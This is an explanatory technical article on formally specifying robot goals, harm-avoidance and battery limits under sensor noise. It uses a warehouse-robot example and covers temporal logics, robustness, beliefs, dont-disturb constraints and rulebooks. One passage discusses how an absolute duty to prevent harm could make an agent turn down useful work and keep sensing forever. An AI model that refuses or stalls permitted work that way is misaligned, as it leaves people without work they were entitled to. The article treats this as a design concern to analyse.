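# Formal specification of robot objectives and safety constraints under sensor uncertainty

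## What is a formal specification, and what does it assume about sensing?

A formal specification states precisely, in a logic or as mathematical constraints, which behaviours of a system are acceptable. For a robot, it covers what the machine must achieve, what resources it may consume and what it must never damage. Because the specification has an exact meaning, software can check whether every behaviour of a given controller meets it (verification) or search for a controller that does (synthesis).

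Formal specification is one of a group of mathematical techniques from computer science called formal methods. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) survey its use in robotics, including in pilotless aircraft, surgical robots and a robotic home assistant. They argue that testing and simulation, which are enough for many engineered systems, are not enough for machines that make their own decisions near people.

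A formal specification for a robot is usually about the true state of the world, but the robot has access only to its sensor readings. Ordinary software mostly doesn't have this problem.

### The warehouse robot

For example, a robot might carry parcels through a warehouse where people also work. It runs for 100 control steps, and in each step it senses, decides and acts once. Its objective is to deliver the parcels, and its resource limit is a battery that holds 10 units of charge. It also has an integrity constraint, which is a requirement that protects something from damage. Here, the robot must stay at least 0.5 m from every person. It measures distance with a standard error of 0.1 m, so if the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of the readings are off by more than 0.1 m.

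These requirements fail in different ways. A parcel still on board at step 60 can acceptably arrive at step 90. Charge drains gradually, so the running total matters. But a single step at 0.3 m from a person violates the integrity constraint for the whole run, whatever the robot does afterwards.

To write a specification exactly, we first need to describe the world. The state is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including where the robot is, whether it has a parcel on board, how much charge remains and where each person stands. For example, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, model a driverless car whose state contains its position, heading and speed, and the ground area that every other vehicle and obstacle covers. Their no-collision rule is that the car's footprint never overlaps that area. A trajectory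 is the sequence of states the system passes through, here s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s₁₀₀.

Logic describes a state more coarsely than a list of coordinates does, using propositions, which are statements that are true or false of the state. The warehouse example uses four: *near* (a person is within 0.5 m), *delivered* (the robot is handing over a parcel), *request* (a new order has just come in) and *charger* (the robot is at the charging station). The labelling function L maps each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. If the robot is at the charger in state s and a person is 0.4 m away, then L(s) = {charger, near}. Applying L to each state in a trajectory gives a sequence of these sets, called a word or a trace.

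### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for the order of events. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues credit its use as a specification language to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in 1977. It keeps the ordinary connectives, "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⇒), and adds operators that refer to later positions in the word. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definitions. Here φ and ψ stand for any formulas:

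- A proposition holds at step i if it belongs to the label set at step i.
- X φ ("next") holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j, with j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually") is short for *true* U φ: at some step from now on, φ holds.
- G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ: at no step from now on does φ fail.

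A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0 of its word. Most requirements people set for mobile robots fit a few patterns.

| Pattern | Formula | Meaning for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | F delivered | At some step the robot hands over a parcel |
| Avoid | G ¬near | At no step is a person within 0.5 m |
| Patrol | G F charger | From every step onward there is a later visit to the charger |
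| Request and response | G (request ⇒ F delivered) | After every order a delivery follows, sooner or later |

Suppose the first five label sets of a run are {request}, {}, {near}, {}, {delivered}, and no further request follows. The run satisfies "deliver" and "request and response". It violates "avoid" because the third set contains near. It also violates ¬near U delivered, a weaker requirement that the robot keep its distance only until the first delivery.

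The order of the symbols matters, and experts also get it wrong. Tumova and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep off a freshly coated epoxy floor, and they print that clause as ¬G epoxy. By their own definitions, this requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some moment, so a robot that drives across the floor and out the other side satisfies it. The requirement they describe in words is G ¬epoxy, which means that the robot is off the epoxy at every moment.

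The "until" operator (U) is also easy to misuse. In *Synthesis for Robots*, a review of the field, Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman (2018) use a mail robot as their example and write "deliver to office B or C but not anywhere else" as (¬Deliver) U (Deliver ∧ (OfficeB ∨ OfficeC)). The formula requires the first delivery to be in B or C but doesn't restrict later ones. This is harmless if the robot carries one package, but not if it carries several.

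The meaning of "next" depends on how time is divided. In Tumova and colleagues' main construction, a new label set begins only when some proposition changes its truth value, so "next" means the next change. With one label set per control step, as in the warehouse, "next" means the next step. Their rule that the robot go to the meeting room right after the kitchen, G (kitchen ⇒ X room), makes sense under the first meaning, but under the second, a robot that spends two consecutive steps in the kitchen violates it.

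LTL formulas describe infinite words, but the warehouse run stops after 100 steps. A common fix is to repeat the final state forever. This works for "deliver" and "avoid" but not for "patrol", because G F charger then holds exactly when the robot finishes at the charger, even if it never went there before. A designer who wants regular visits within a finite shift has to specify how often they should happen, say once every 25 steps.

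### Safety and liveness

"Avoid" and "deliver" requirements differ in when one can tell they have failed. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made this difference exact in *Defining Liveness*, where they treat a property P as the set of acceptable infinite sequences of states.

P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite prefix with no continuation in P. G ¬near is a safety property. For example, if a person is within 0.5 m at step 3, the sequence violates G ¬near whatever happens later.

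P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued so that the whole sequence is in P. F delivered is a liveness property because a robot that has delivered nothing for a million steps might still deliver at the next one. The definition allows any sequence of states, including ones that no actual robot could produce. A robot stranded in an aisle with a flat battery has therefore not violated F delivered, though anyone watching would say it had failed.

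Many requirements combine safety and liveness. "Keep clear of people until the parcel is delivered" has a safety part (no person comes near before the delivery) and a liveness part (the delivery happens). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L* be the set of all sequences except those in P̄ but not in P. Then P is the intersection of P̄ and L*, so we only need to show that L* is a liveness property. If it were not, some finite stretch would have all its continuations in P̄ but outside P. Deleting those continuations from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of P̄.

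A safety property in this sense need not concern harm. "Never deliver anything" is a safety property, and so is "deliver within 100 steps", because once a run reaches step 100 without a delivery, nothing later can satisfy the requirement. Robotics uses the term more loosely. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe safety specifications as rules for how the robot should always behave and liveness specifications as goals it must eventually reach, and they allow either kind to have a finite horizon. Under the 1985 definition, however, a goal with a deadline is a safety property, and over a shift of fixed length so is every one of the warehouse robot's requirements.

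Safety properties are attractive to check while a robot is running because any violation becomes final at a definite moment. The robot's actual sequence of states determines that moment, however, and a robot with a 0.1 m sensor error can pass through it without any sign in its readings.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness value

The labelling function discards a great deal of information. For example, it gives a person at 0.51 m and a person at 5 m the same label, "not near". LTL also doesn't measure elapsed time, so a delivery next week satisfies F delivered just as one in the next minute does.

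*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), which handles both. Its basic statements are inequalities of the form μ(x) ≥ 0, where μ is a real-valued function of the state x. If d is the distance to the nearest person, the integrity constraint uses μ = d − 0.5. The temporal operators carry time intervals. G[0,100] (d ≥ 0.5) requires the distance to stay at least 0.5 throughout the run, and F[0,100] delivered sets a deadline for delivery. Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that a formula whose intervals are all finite can be decided from a finite stretch of trajectory, and that the upper limits of nested intervals add up. If one operator covers [0,10] and another inside it covers [1,6], 16 time units are always enough.

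Besides a yes or no, STL gives a number, the robustness value, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. Tumova and colleagues trace it to Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. One computes it from the inside of the formula outward:

- For an inequality μ(x) ≥ 0, the value at time t is μ(x(t)).
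- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" the larger.
- "Always" takes the minimum over the interval, and "eventually" takes the maximum.

"Always" takes the minimum because it is only as well satisfied as its worst moment, while "eventually" needs just one good moment. Suppose the robot passes a person and the true distances over five steps are these:

| Step | Distance d (m) | d − 0.5 | d − 1.0 |
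|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

"Always at least 0.5 m" has robustness 0.12, the smallest entry in its column. "Eventually at least 1 m" has robustness 0.40, the largest entry in the last column. Joining the two with "and" gives 0.12, the smaller of the two values. A stricter rule, "always at least 1 m", has robustness −0.38, so the trajectory violates it by 38 cm at the worst point.

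The number gives a tolerance for error. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, begin with two signals that both meet the rule "if the value drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units". One barely meets it, and a little bounded noise could make that signal violate the rule. They define the robustness degree of a signal as its distance from the nearest signal with the opposite verdict. If the degree is ε, then every signal that stays within ε of the original at all times gets the same verdict. For the five steps above, "always at least 0.5 m" remains true if the error in every distance is smaller than 0.12 m. That is a small margin for this robot, since 0.12 m is only 1.2 standard errors of its sensor.

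Kress-Gazit and colleagues equate the size of the computed value with this distance. Fainekos and Pappas prove only that the min-and-max recipe gives a number no larger than the true tolerance, so any error is on the cautious side. For example, the formula "the distance is at least 0.5 m or it is not" is always true, so it tolerates any error, yet at d = 0.62 the recipe gives the larger of 0.12 and −0.12, which is 0.12.

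If the specification joins the distance rule to a battery rule with "and", the combined value is the smaller of 0.12 metres and, say, 3 units of charge, so it depends on the choice of units. Someone has to decide how many centimetres of clearance are worth one unit of charge before the combined value is meaningful.

Errors in time matter as well as errors in space. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines spatial robustness as the largest disturbance that a signal can undergo at every moment without violating the requirement, and lists measurement uncertainty as one source of such disturbance. Temporal robustness is likewise the largest shift in time that the signal can undergo, for instance from a sensing delay. The paper shows that the two values, if calculated separately, may not hold at the same time. A signal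 might meet the requirement under a 0.12 m error alone and under a three-step delay alone, but violate it under both. The paper therefore describes robustness as a set of pairs, each combining a spatial error and a time shift under which the signal still meets the requirement.

### How a specification differs from a reward function

In machine learning, the more familiar way to specify an objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The planner then maximises the expected total. If the warehouse robot earns 10 points per parcel and loses 4 for each step spent too close to a person, the best plan will briefly pass too close to someone whenever that allows an extra delivery. The formula F delivered ∧ G ¬near rules out this trade-off, because a run either satisfies it or does not. A formula can also express order and memory directly, whereas a reward that depends only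 on the current state cannot reflect whether the robot picked up the parcel before reaching the drop-off point, unless the designer adds that fact to the state. However, if no plan satisfies the formula, a planner that treats it as a hard constraint returns nothing. Tumova and colleagues therefore distinguish the hard-constraint problem from one in which the planner maximises the degree of satisfaction, for example the robustness value. This second version can still return the least bad plan, but it allows trade-offs again.

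### Observations and beliefs

The definitions so far don't involve sensors. An observation is what the sensors report about the state, and it may be wrong or incomplete. When the warehouse robot observes a distance of 0.6 m, the person may actually be 0.4 m away.

The standard model for acting in this position is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In the monograph by Wongpiromsarn and colleagues it comes third in a line of increasingly expressive models, after plain transition systems and after Markov decision processes, in which actions have random outcomes but the robot sees the state. A POMDP consists of:

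- a set of states, a set of actions and a set of possible observations;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- observation probabilities O(z | s′), the chance of observing z when the state is s′;
- a starting belief, and a reward function or a specification that defines success.

"Markov" means that the chances for the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history.

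The belief, b, is the robot's probability distribution over the possible states, given its past observations and actions. After each action and observation the software updates it in two stages. It first predicts, by pushing the old belief through the transition probabilities. It then corrects, by weighting each state by how well that state explains the observation:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

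N is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The correction is Bayes' rule.

Suppose a person can stand in only two places, 0.4 m or 0.7 m from the robot. The robot initially assigns probability 1 to the person being at 0.7 m. During the next step, the person moves to 0.4 m with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays put. The predicted belief then assigns probability 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 to 0.7 m.

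Now the sensor reads 0.6 m. If the person is at 0.4 m, the reading is off by two standard errors, and on a bell curve its relative likelihood is e⁻² ≈ 0.135. If the person is at 0.7 m, it is off by one, and the likelihood is e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.607. The new probability that the person is at 0.4 m is

(0.2 × 0.135) / (0.2 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 0.607) ≈ 0.053.

The reading is 10 cm above the 0.5 m limit, but there is still about a 5% chance that the robot is violating its integrity constraint. If the sensor had read 0.45 m instead, the same calculation would give an 83% chance of violation. A robot that treated this reading as exact would report a violation and be wrong about one time in six.

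The accuracy of these figures depends on the assumed probabilities. If people step towards the robot half the time, the chance of violation after a reading of 0.6 m is 18%, not 5%. For real robots, positions are also continuous, so the sum becomes an integral that software usually approximates. In one of their examples, Tumova and colleagues use an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that represents the belief as a bell curve and updates only its mean and spread.

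### What the labelling function takes for granted

The labelling function L takes a state and returns the propositions that are true in it. The robot doesn't know the state and has only an observation z and a belief b. Adding up the belief over all states in which *near* is true, as in the calculation above, gives a probability. LTL cannot represent probabilities, but separate logics exist for requirements about them.

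Much of the literature avoids the gap by assumption. Kress-Gazit and colleagues assume that perception software has already reduced camera and range data to symbols such as "person detected", each true or false, and they leave that software outside the scope of their review. This division of labour is reasonable, and they acknowledge that their guarantees hold only for the model and that success in practice depends on how faithful the model is.

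The formula G (detected ⇒ X stopped) is a requirement on how the robot responds to its own perception software. A robot can satisfy it for 100 steps and still walk into someone the camera missed. G ¬near instead requires that the robot never actually be near a person. Getting from the first kind of formula to the second takes a further premise, that *detected* is true whenever a person is close enough to matter, and this premise can't be established by reasoning within the logic.

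A proof that the warehouse robot satisfies G ¬near is about the word L(s₀), L(s₁), L(s₂), …, where each sᵢ is the true state at step i. The robot chooses its moves without observing any of these states.

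## How can harm and integrity be written as constraints?

The 0.5 m rule is easy to write as a constraint because it concerns one quantity and one limit. "Do no harm" is much harder, since a warehouse holds thousands of things that a robot could break, block or leave in the wrong place. The best-known general rule is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 story, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. Roboticists often refer to the laws, but according to Princeton University's *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026), there are few if any efforts to implement them.

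In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) define two constraints to rule out plans that achieve their goals but do damage. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In the other, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files. The constraints are defined for classical planning, in which software searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a known initial state to a goal.

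### dont-disturb and restore

Let W₀ describe the world before the plan starts, and let Wⱼ describe it after the j-th of n actions. C is a logical sentence, such as "x is upright", that may contain variables. A substitution θ replaces the variables with particular objects, so Cθ might be "carton 7 is upright". W₀ ⊨ Cθ, read "W₀ entails Cθ", means that the description W₀ guarantees that Cθ is true.

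A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j from 1 to n and every substitution θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ.

A plan satisfies restore(C), relative to a goal G, if for every θ,

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ.

The second constraint, restore, applies only to the final state, so the warehouse robot may push a trolley aside as long as it puts the trolley back. Its last part exempts the robot if the goal itself contradicts C, for example if someone ordered it to move that trolley.

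Weld and Etzioni rank dont-disturb above the goal and the goal above restore. A robot should therefore deliver a parcel even if it has to leave a trolley out of place, but it must not deliver the parcel if it has to break something. Their planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds clean-up actions and drops any clean-up it can't achieve. The formula for restore is slightly stricter than this policy, because it allows a mess only if the goal entails it, not if the mess is merely unavoidable. The planner can also leave an avoidable mess, since it doesn't take tidiness into account when choosing how to reach the goal.

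### Four repairs for a harmful action

The planner checks each action before adding it to the plan. In the paper's main example, the constraint is

dont-disturb(written_to_tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file)),

which means that every f that starts out on backup tape or on the disk must remain on at least one of them. To free disk space, the planner considers the command that deletes paper.tex. The effect of this command is that paper.tex is no longer a file. The planner works out when that effect would violate the constraint, and the answer is "if paper.tex is not on tape". It then has four possible repairs:

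- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner accepts the action. This fails here because paper.tex existed at the start. It would work for a temporary file that the agent had created during the plan.
- **Confront.** Some actions do damage only under a certain condition, and the planner can make that condition false beforehand. Deletion is unconditional, so this fails too. It would work for a command that moves a file and overwrites another only if the new name is taken.
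- **Evade.** The planner can make sure that the violating condition is false after the action. Here it copies paper.tex to tape and then deletes it.
- **Refuse.** Otherwise the planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space. If there is none, the agent turns down the request.

Each check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. By contrast, Weld and Etzioni considered it intractable to prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless. The total search can still take much longer, because the planner may have to look further for a safe plan, and it may never stop if none exists.

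### How dont-disturb differs from "always"

In LTL, dont-disturb(C) corresponds to Cθ ⇒ G Cθ at step 0 for each θ, while "always C" is G Cθ. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, study the "always" version, in which a bad condition must be false throughout the plan. Control barrier functions also enforce an "always" requirement by keeping a robot inside a set of safe states. Suppose carton 7 is already lying on the floor when the shift starts. "Every carton is always upright" is then false before the robot moves, and no plan can satisfy it. The constraint dont-disturb(upright(x)) can still be satisfied, because it only requires cartons that were upright at the start to stay upright.

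Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because a plan with no actions satisfies all of them, provided that nobody else changes the world. Suppose one manager wants a fire door always open and another wants it always closed. No plan satisfies both "always" rules, but dont-disturb(open) and dont-disturb(closed) together mean "leave the door as it is". For ordinary constraints in first-order logic, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set is consistent.

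Forbidding any change to P takes two dont-disturb constraints, one for P(x) and one for ¬P(x). In one illustration, Weld and Etzioni write that the single constraint dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)) does this, but by their own definition it requires nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start.

A drawback of this consistency is that the constraint doesn't protect against harm already under way. If a person is 0.4 m from the robot when it starts, dont-disturb("x is at least 0.5 m away") doesn't cover that person, so the robot may move closer.

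Someone also has to list everything worth protecting. One alternative is to penalise every change that the goal did not call for. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a small simulated world where a robot truck leaves oil in every cell it touches, which can block a beaver and a raccoon from three goals. An ordinary plan changed 17 facts that the goal did not mention and blocked all three goals. A planner that minimised changes changed 13 but still blocked all three. A planner that tried to keep the animals' goals reachable blocked only one, though it took 38 seconds instead of half a second. Counting changes is therefore a poor measure of harm. Every version also depends on the vocabulary. If no proposition represents whether a vase is broken, the software can't take a broken vase into account.

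### The shelf the robot has not looked at

Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a predictable result. They list weakening these assumptions among their open problems. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) regard incomplete models as inevitable for systems outside controlled settings.

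Suppose the warehouse robot has to push a parcel to the back of an unscanned shelf where a carton of glasses is standing. Its constraint is dont-disturb(intact(x)). The description W₀ contains nothing about the carton, so it does not entail that the carton is intact. The "if" part of the definition is therefore false, and a plan that smashes the glasses satisfies the constraint. The constraint thus protects fewer objects when the robot has scanned less. Many planners also treat any proposition missing from the description as false. Such a planner would treat "the carton is not intact" as already true in W₀ and disavow the damage.

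We could instead let W₀ stand for the real initial state. This protects the carton, but the robot can't check whether its plan is safe. It has to leave every unseen shelf alone or scan it first, and no number of scans can make it certain that a shelf is empty. Say half of all shelves have a carton in the way and the scanner misses one carton in ten. After one scan that shows an empty shelf, the chance of a carton is still 9%. If a second scan also shows an empty shelf and the errors are independent, the chance is 1%.

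Sensors can also fail to measure what the constraint is about. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* describes a robot that avoided heat sources, which a researcher told the press met the First Law because it could avoid people.

The second half of the First Law, about harm through inaction, makes this worse. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it also prevents people from harming themselves, and they sketch a version of dont-disturb that covers other people's actions. They worry that an agent with incomplete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time sensing for dangers it could prevent. Under an absolute duty to prevent harm, another scan is always worth making, because the last one could always have missed something.

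### Pynadath and Tambe's reply

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, responded to the call to arms by moving the problem into a Markov decision process, where actions have random outcomes. Their software computes a policy, which assigns an action to each state, and it maximises expected reward subject to safety constraints. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, define four types:

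- A forbidden state is one that the agent must reach with probability 0.
- A forbidden action is one that the agent must take in a given state with probability 0.
- A required state is one that the agent must eventually reach with probability 1.
- A required action is one that the agent must eventually take in a given state with probability 1.

If the constraints forbid every action in some state, the agent must never enter that state, so any earlier action that might lead there is forbidden too. A warehouse robot that could get trapped in a narrow aisle with a person coming towards it would have to stay out of the aisle.

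The group used this approach in Electric Elves, a system of software assistants that managed meetings for ten researchers over seven months in 2000. Some users forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. The reward function penalized both waiting for a user and interrupting one, so the software could calculate whether an answer was worth the delay. A similar method might keep a robot from sensing endlessly, because it could weigh the benefit of another scan against the time it takes.

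The safety constraints still don't allow any such weighing. If the probability of breaking the glasses must be 0, the robot can't push the parcel when there is a 1% chance, or even a one-in-a-billion chance, that the glasses are on the shelf, because the push might break them. A Markov decision process also assumes the current state is known. The robot doesn't know whether the glasses are on the shelf, so it needs a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) instead.

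### When the requirements conflict

A software assistant can refuse a request if it can't satisfy its constraints, but a robot in motion may have no safe way to refuse. An essay in Scientific American gives the examples of a self-driving car that has to move to avoid a collision and a care robot that has to catch a falling person.

The method in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) finds a plan that satisfies the most important parts of the specification when a hard-constraint planner would return nothing. This requires a measure of how badly a plan breaks a rule. Tumova, in *Formal methods for robot planning*, defines the level of violation as the total duration of the steps that must be deleted for the rest of the trace to satisfy the formula, multiplied by a penalty for that rule. If the robot is too close to a person at steps 3 and 4 only, deleting those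 two steps leaves a trace that satisfies G ¬near, so the level is two steps times the penalty. To find the best plan, the software adds transitions to the automaton that checks each rule, and each added transition skips a step and incurs a penalty. The path with the lowest total penalty through the combined graph of robot and rules is the plan with the least violation.

This measure takes account of how long a violation lasts but not how severe it is, so a step at 0.49 m from a person counts as much as one at 0.05 m. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, allows any measure of severity. A rule is a function r that gives each possible outcome x a number r(x) ≥ 0, where 0 means full compliance. For collisions with people, the paper suggests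 using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone will still brake.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less. If the designer ranks all the rules in a single line, outcomes are ordered lexicographically, like words in a dictionary. The top rule determines the order, and each lower rule matters only if the outcomes tie on every rule above it. The designer may also give two rules equal rank or leave their relative priority unspecified.

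For example, suppose a person steps out of a side aisle in front of the warehouse robot, which has three options:

| Option | Distance below 0.5 m | Cartons knocked over | Scrapes to the robot | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop and let the person squeeze past | 0.2 m | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Back into a shelf | 0 m | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Turn into the wall | 0 m | 0 | 1 | 20 |

If the designer ranks people first, then goods, then the robot, then delay, the robot scrapes the wall. The distance rule eliminates stopping, and the goods rule eliminates backing into the shelf. If the designer ranks the robot above the goods, it backs into the shelf. If the designer does not rank the robot against the goods, the software may choose either the shelf or the wall.

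A weighted sum can give a different answer. With penalties of 100 points per metre, 15 per carton, 25 per scrape and 1 per step of delay, the total is 25 points for stopping, 40 for the shelf and 45 for the wall. The robot therefore stops, and the person passes only 0.3 m away. A higher weight on distance would fix this case, but Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that suitable weights depend heavily on the scenario and that people easily misinterpret them.

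Under strict priority, a difference smaller than the sensor's error can decide what the robot does. Suppose the robot estimates that turning into the wall would leave it 0.49 m from the person, while backing into the shelf would leave it 0.51 m away. It will then knock over two cartons to avoid a 1 cm violation, although its sensor has a standard error of 10 cm. To make the problem solvable with an ordinary solver, Halder and colleagues round each violation to one of a limited number of levels, write the levels in binary, and join them, highest priority first, into a single number to minimise. Coarse rounding would also make most differences of a centimetre count as ties. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the rulebook itself to uncertain outcomes.

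Someone still has to choose the order, and the choice can change which vehicle a car hits and how fast. Censi and colleagues fed a car's planner false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before impact. When avoiding collisions for which the car was at fault had higher priority, the planner kept the car in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic, which made the impact faster. Censi and colleagues argue that national regulation, rather than engineers, should settle such priorities after public debate.

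### The surroundings and the robot itself

The warehouse example has separate rules for goods and for the robot because integrity can mean the integrity of the surroundings or of the machine. (In navigation, it means how far a position estimate can be trusted.) Both kinds of rule use the same syntax, with dont-disturb(works(gripper)) protecting the robot and dont-disturb(intact(x)) protecting the cartons. They differ mainly in priority. Asimov's Third Law puts the robot's survival last, and Weld and Etzioni formalise only parts of the First Law.

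The Conversation's *Asimov's laws of robotics aren't the moral guidelines they appear to be* recounts Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot sent to fetch selenium goes round in circles because obeying its order conflicts with protecting itself. Under a strict ranking of the laws, it would have fetched the selenium.

Some damage to the robot endangers people, so the robot should not always come last. A scraped casing only costs money, but a robot with a broken brake or distance sensor can no longer reliably keep at least 0.5 m away from people. The designer needs to give the brakes and sensors a much higher priority than the casing, and probably a higher one than the cargo.

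## How are limits on energy and other resources specified?

A robot can deliver its parcels and break nothing but still waste charge. Weld and Etzioni considered wasting resources a kind of harm, but dont-disturb is unsuitable for preventing it because a robot has to use some charge to do its job. They suggested a further constraint, min-consume, which would require an agent to use as little of a resource as possible while achieving its goals, but left it as an open problem.

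A planner can check dont-disturb one action at a time, but to check min-consume it has to compare whole plans. If the warehouse robot finds a delivery plan that uses 6 units of charge, it must make sure no other delivery plan uses less before it knows that this one satisfies the constraint. In the worst case, it has to examine every plan that achieves the goal. A fixed limit, such as at most 10 units, is much easier to check because the planner only has to add up what the plan's actions consume.

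"As little as possible" is also ambiguous when consumption varies. Suppose one route uses 4 units of energy with probability 0.9 and 12 units with probability 0.1, because a blocked aisle sometimes forces a long detour. Another route always uses 6 units. The first route uses less on average (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 12 = 4.8 units), but it strands a robot with a 10-unit battery one time in ten.

### A limit on the average

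A constrained POMDP takes the usual model of a robot that can't see its state, assigns a cost to each action, and requires the expected total cost to stay within a budget. The route that averages 4.8 units satisfies a budget of 5, but a robot that makes the trip 20 times, recharging fully before each one, has only a 12% chance of completing them all. Average limits suit quantities like an electricity bill, where a cheap day makes up for an expensive one, but not a battery, because using less energy on one trip doesn't stop it from running out on another.

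*Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs with Application to Constrained RL* (2020) gives an example in which the best action under an average budget differs from the best action under a hard budget. The budget is 0.5. One action always costs 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.5. The other costs 0.5 on average but sometimes more, and it earns only 0.4 on average if overspending ends the run. A learning algorithm designed for average budgets settles on the second action. With a hard budget, the best action can also depend on how much of the budget is left.

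A limit on average consumption also allows low consumption in one branch of a plan to offset high consumption in another. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the best overall plan may therefore not consist of the best plans for its parts. This makes standard dynamic programming difficult to use, because it builds a solution from the solutions to smaller problems.

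*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) measures how much a limit on expected cost and poor sensing each reduce a robot's reward in a small grid world. Without a limit, a robot with noisy observations earned a reward of 3.898 and incurred a cost of 1.302. Limiting expected cost to about 0.692 reduced its reward to 3.426. A robot that saw its state exactly earned 4.162 under the same limit. Poor sensing reduced reward more (by 0.74) than the limit did (by 0.47), although the software only approximated the best plans for the robot with noisy observations.

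### A level that must never run out

A specification can instead limit the battery level at every step. In an energy model, each action adds a positive or negative number to the level, so a robot can recharge a little at a time. In a consumption model, actions only use up charge, and reload states, such as charging stations, refill the battery to capacity.

Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, show that planning is easier with the consumption model than with energy models. If the robot can see its state, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy that never runs out of the resource and keeps returning to its goal with probability 1. They note that a polynomial-time algorithm for energy models would require a theoretical breakthrough.

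In one example, the battery holds 20 units and the robot needs at least 10 to attempt the goal safely. A policy that works is to try for the goal with 10 units or more and otherwise recharge. Always heading for the goal may drain the battery, and the robot never reaches the goal if it always heads for the charger.

A hard limit must hold for every possible outcome, however unlikely, just as a ban on reaching a forbidden state must. *Energy and Mean-Payoff Parity Markov Decision Processes* (2011) treats a decision process with a hard energy limit as equivalent to a game in which an opponent chooses every random outcome. A robot with 10 units of energy therefore can't take a route that may use 12 units unless it can turn back or recharge on the way.

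Time can also be a resource of this kind. The warehouse robot starts with a budget of 100 steps and cannot gain more. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Controller Synthesis for Consumption Games with Multiple Resource Types*, introduced consumption models that track several resources at once. They showed that the resulting problems are computationally hard in general, but solvable in polynomial time if the number of resource types is fixed and the amounts are bounded.

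Standard tools don't always accept a hard limit. *Synthesising Robust Controllers for Robot Collectives with Recurrent Tasks* (2024) reports that the verification tool PRISM couldn't use "the battery is never empty" as a constraint when searching for a strategy. The designers instead gave an empty battery a penalty too large for any energy saving to offset.

### Hard limits when the robot can't see its state

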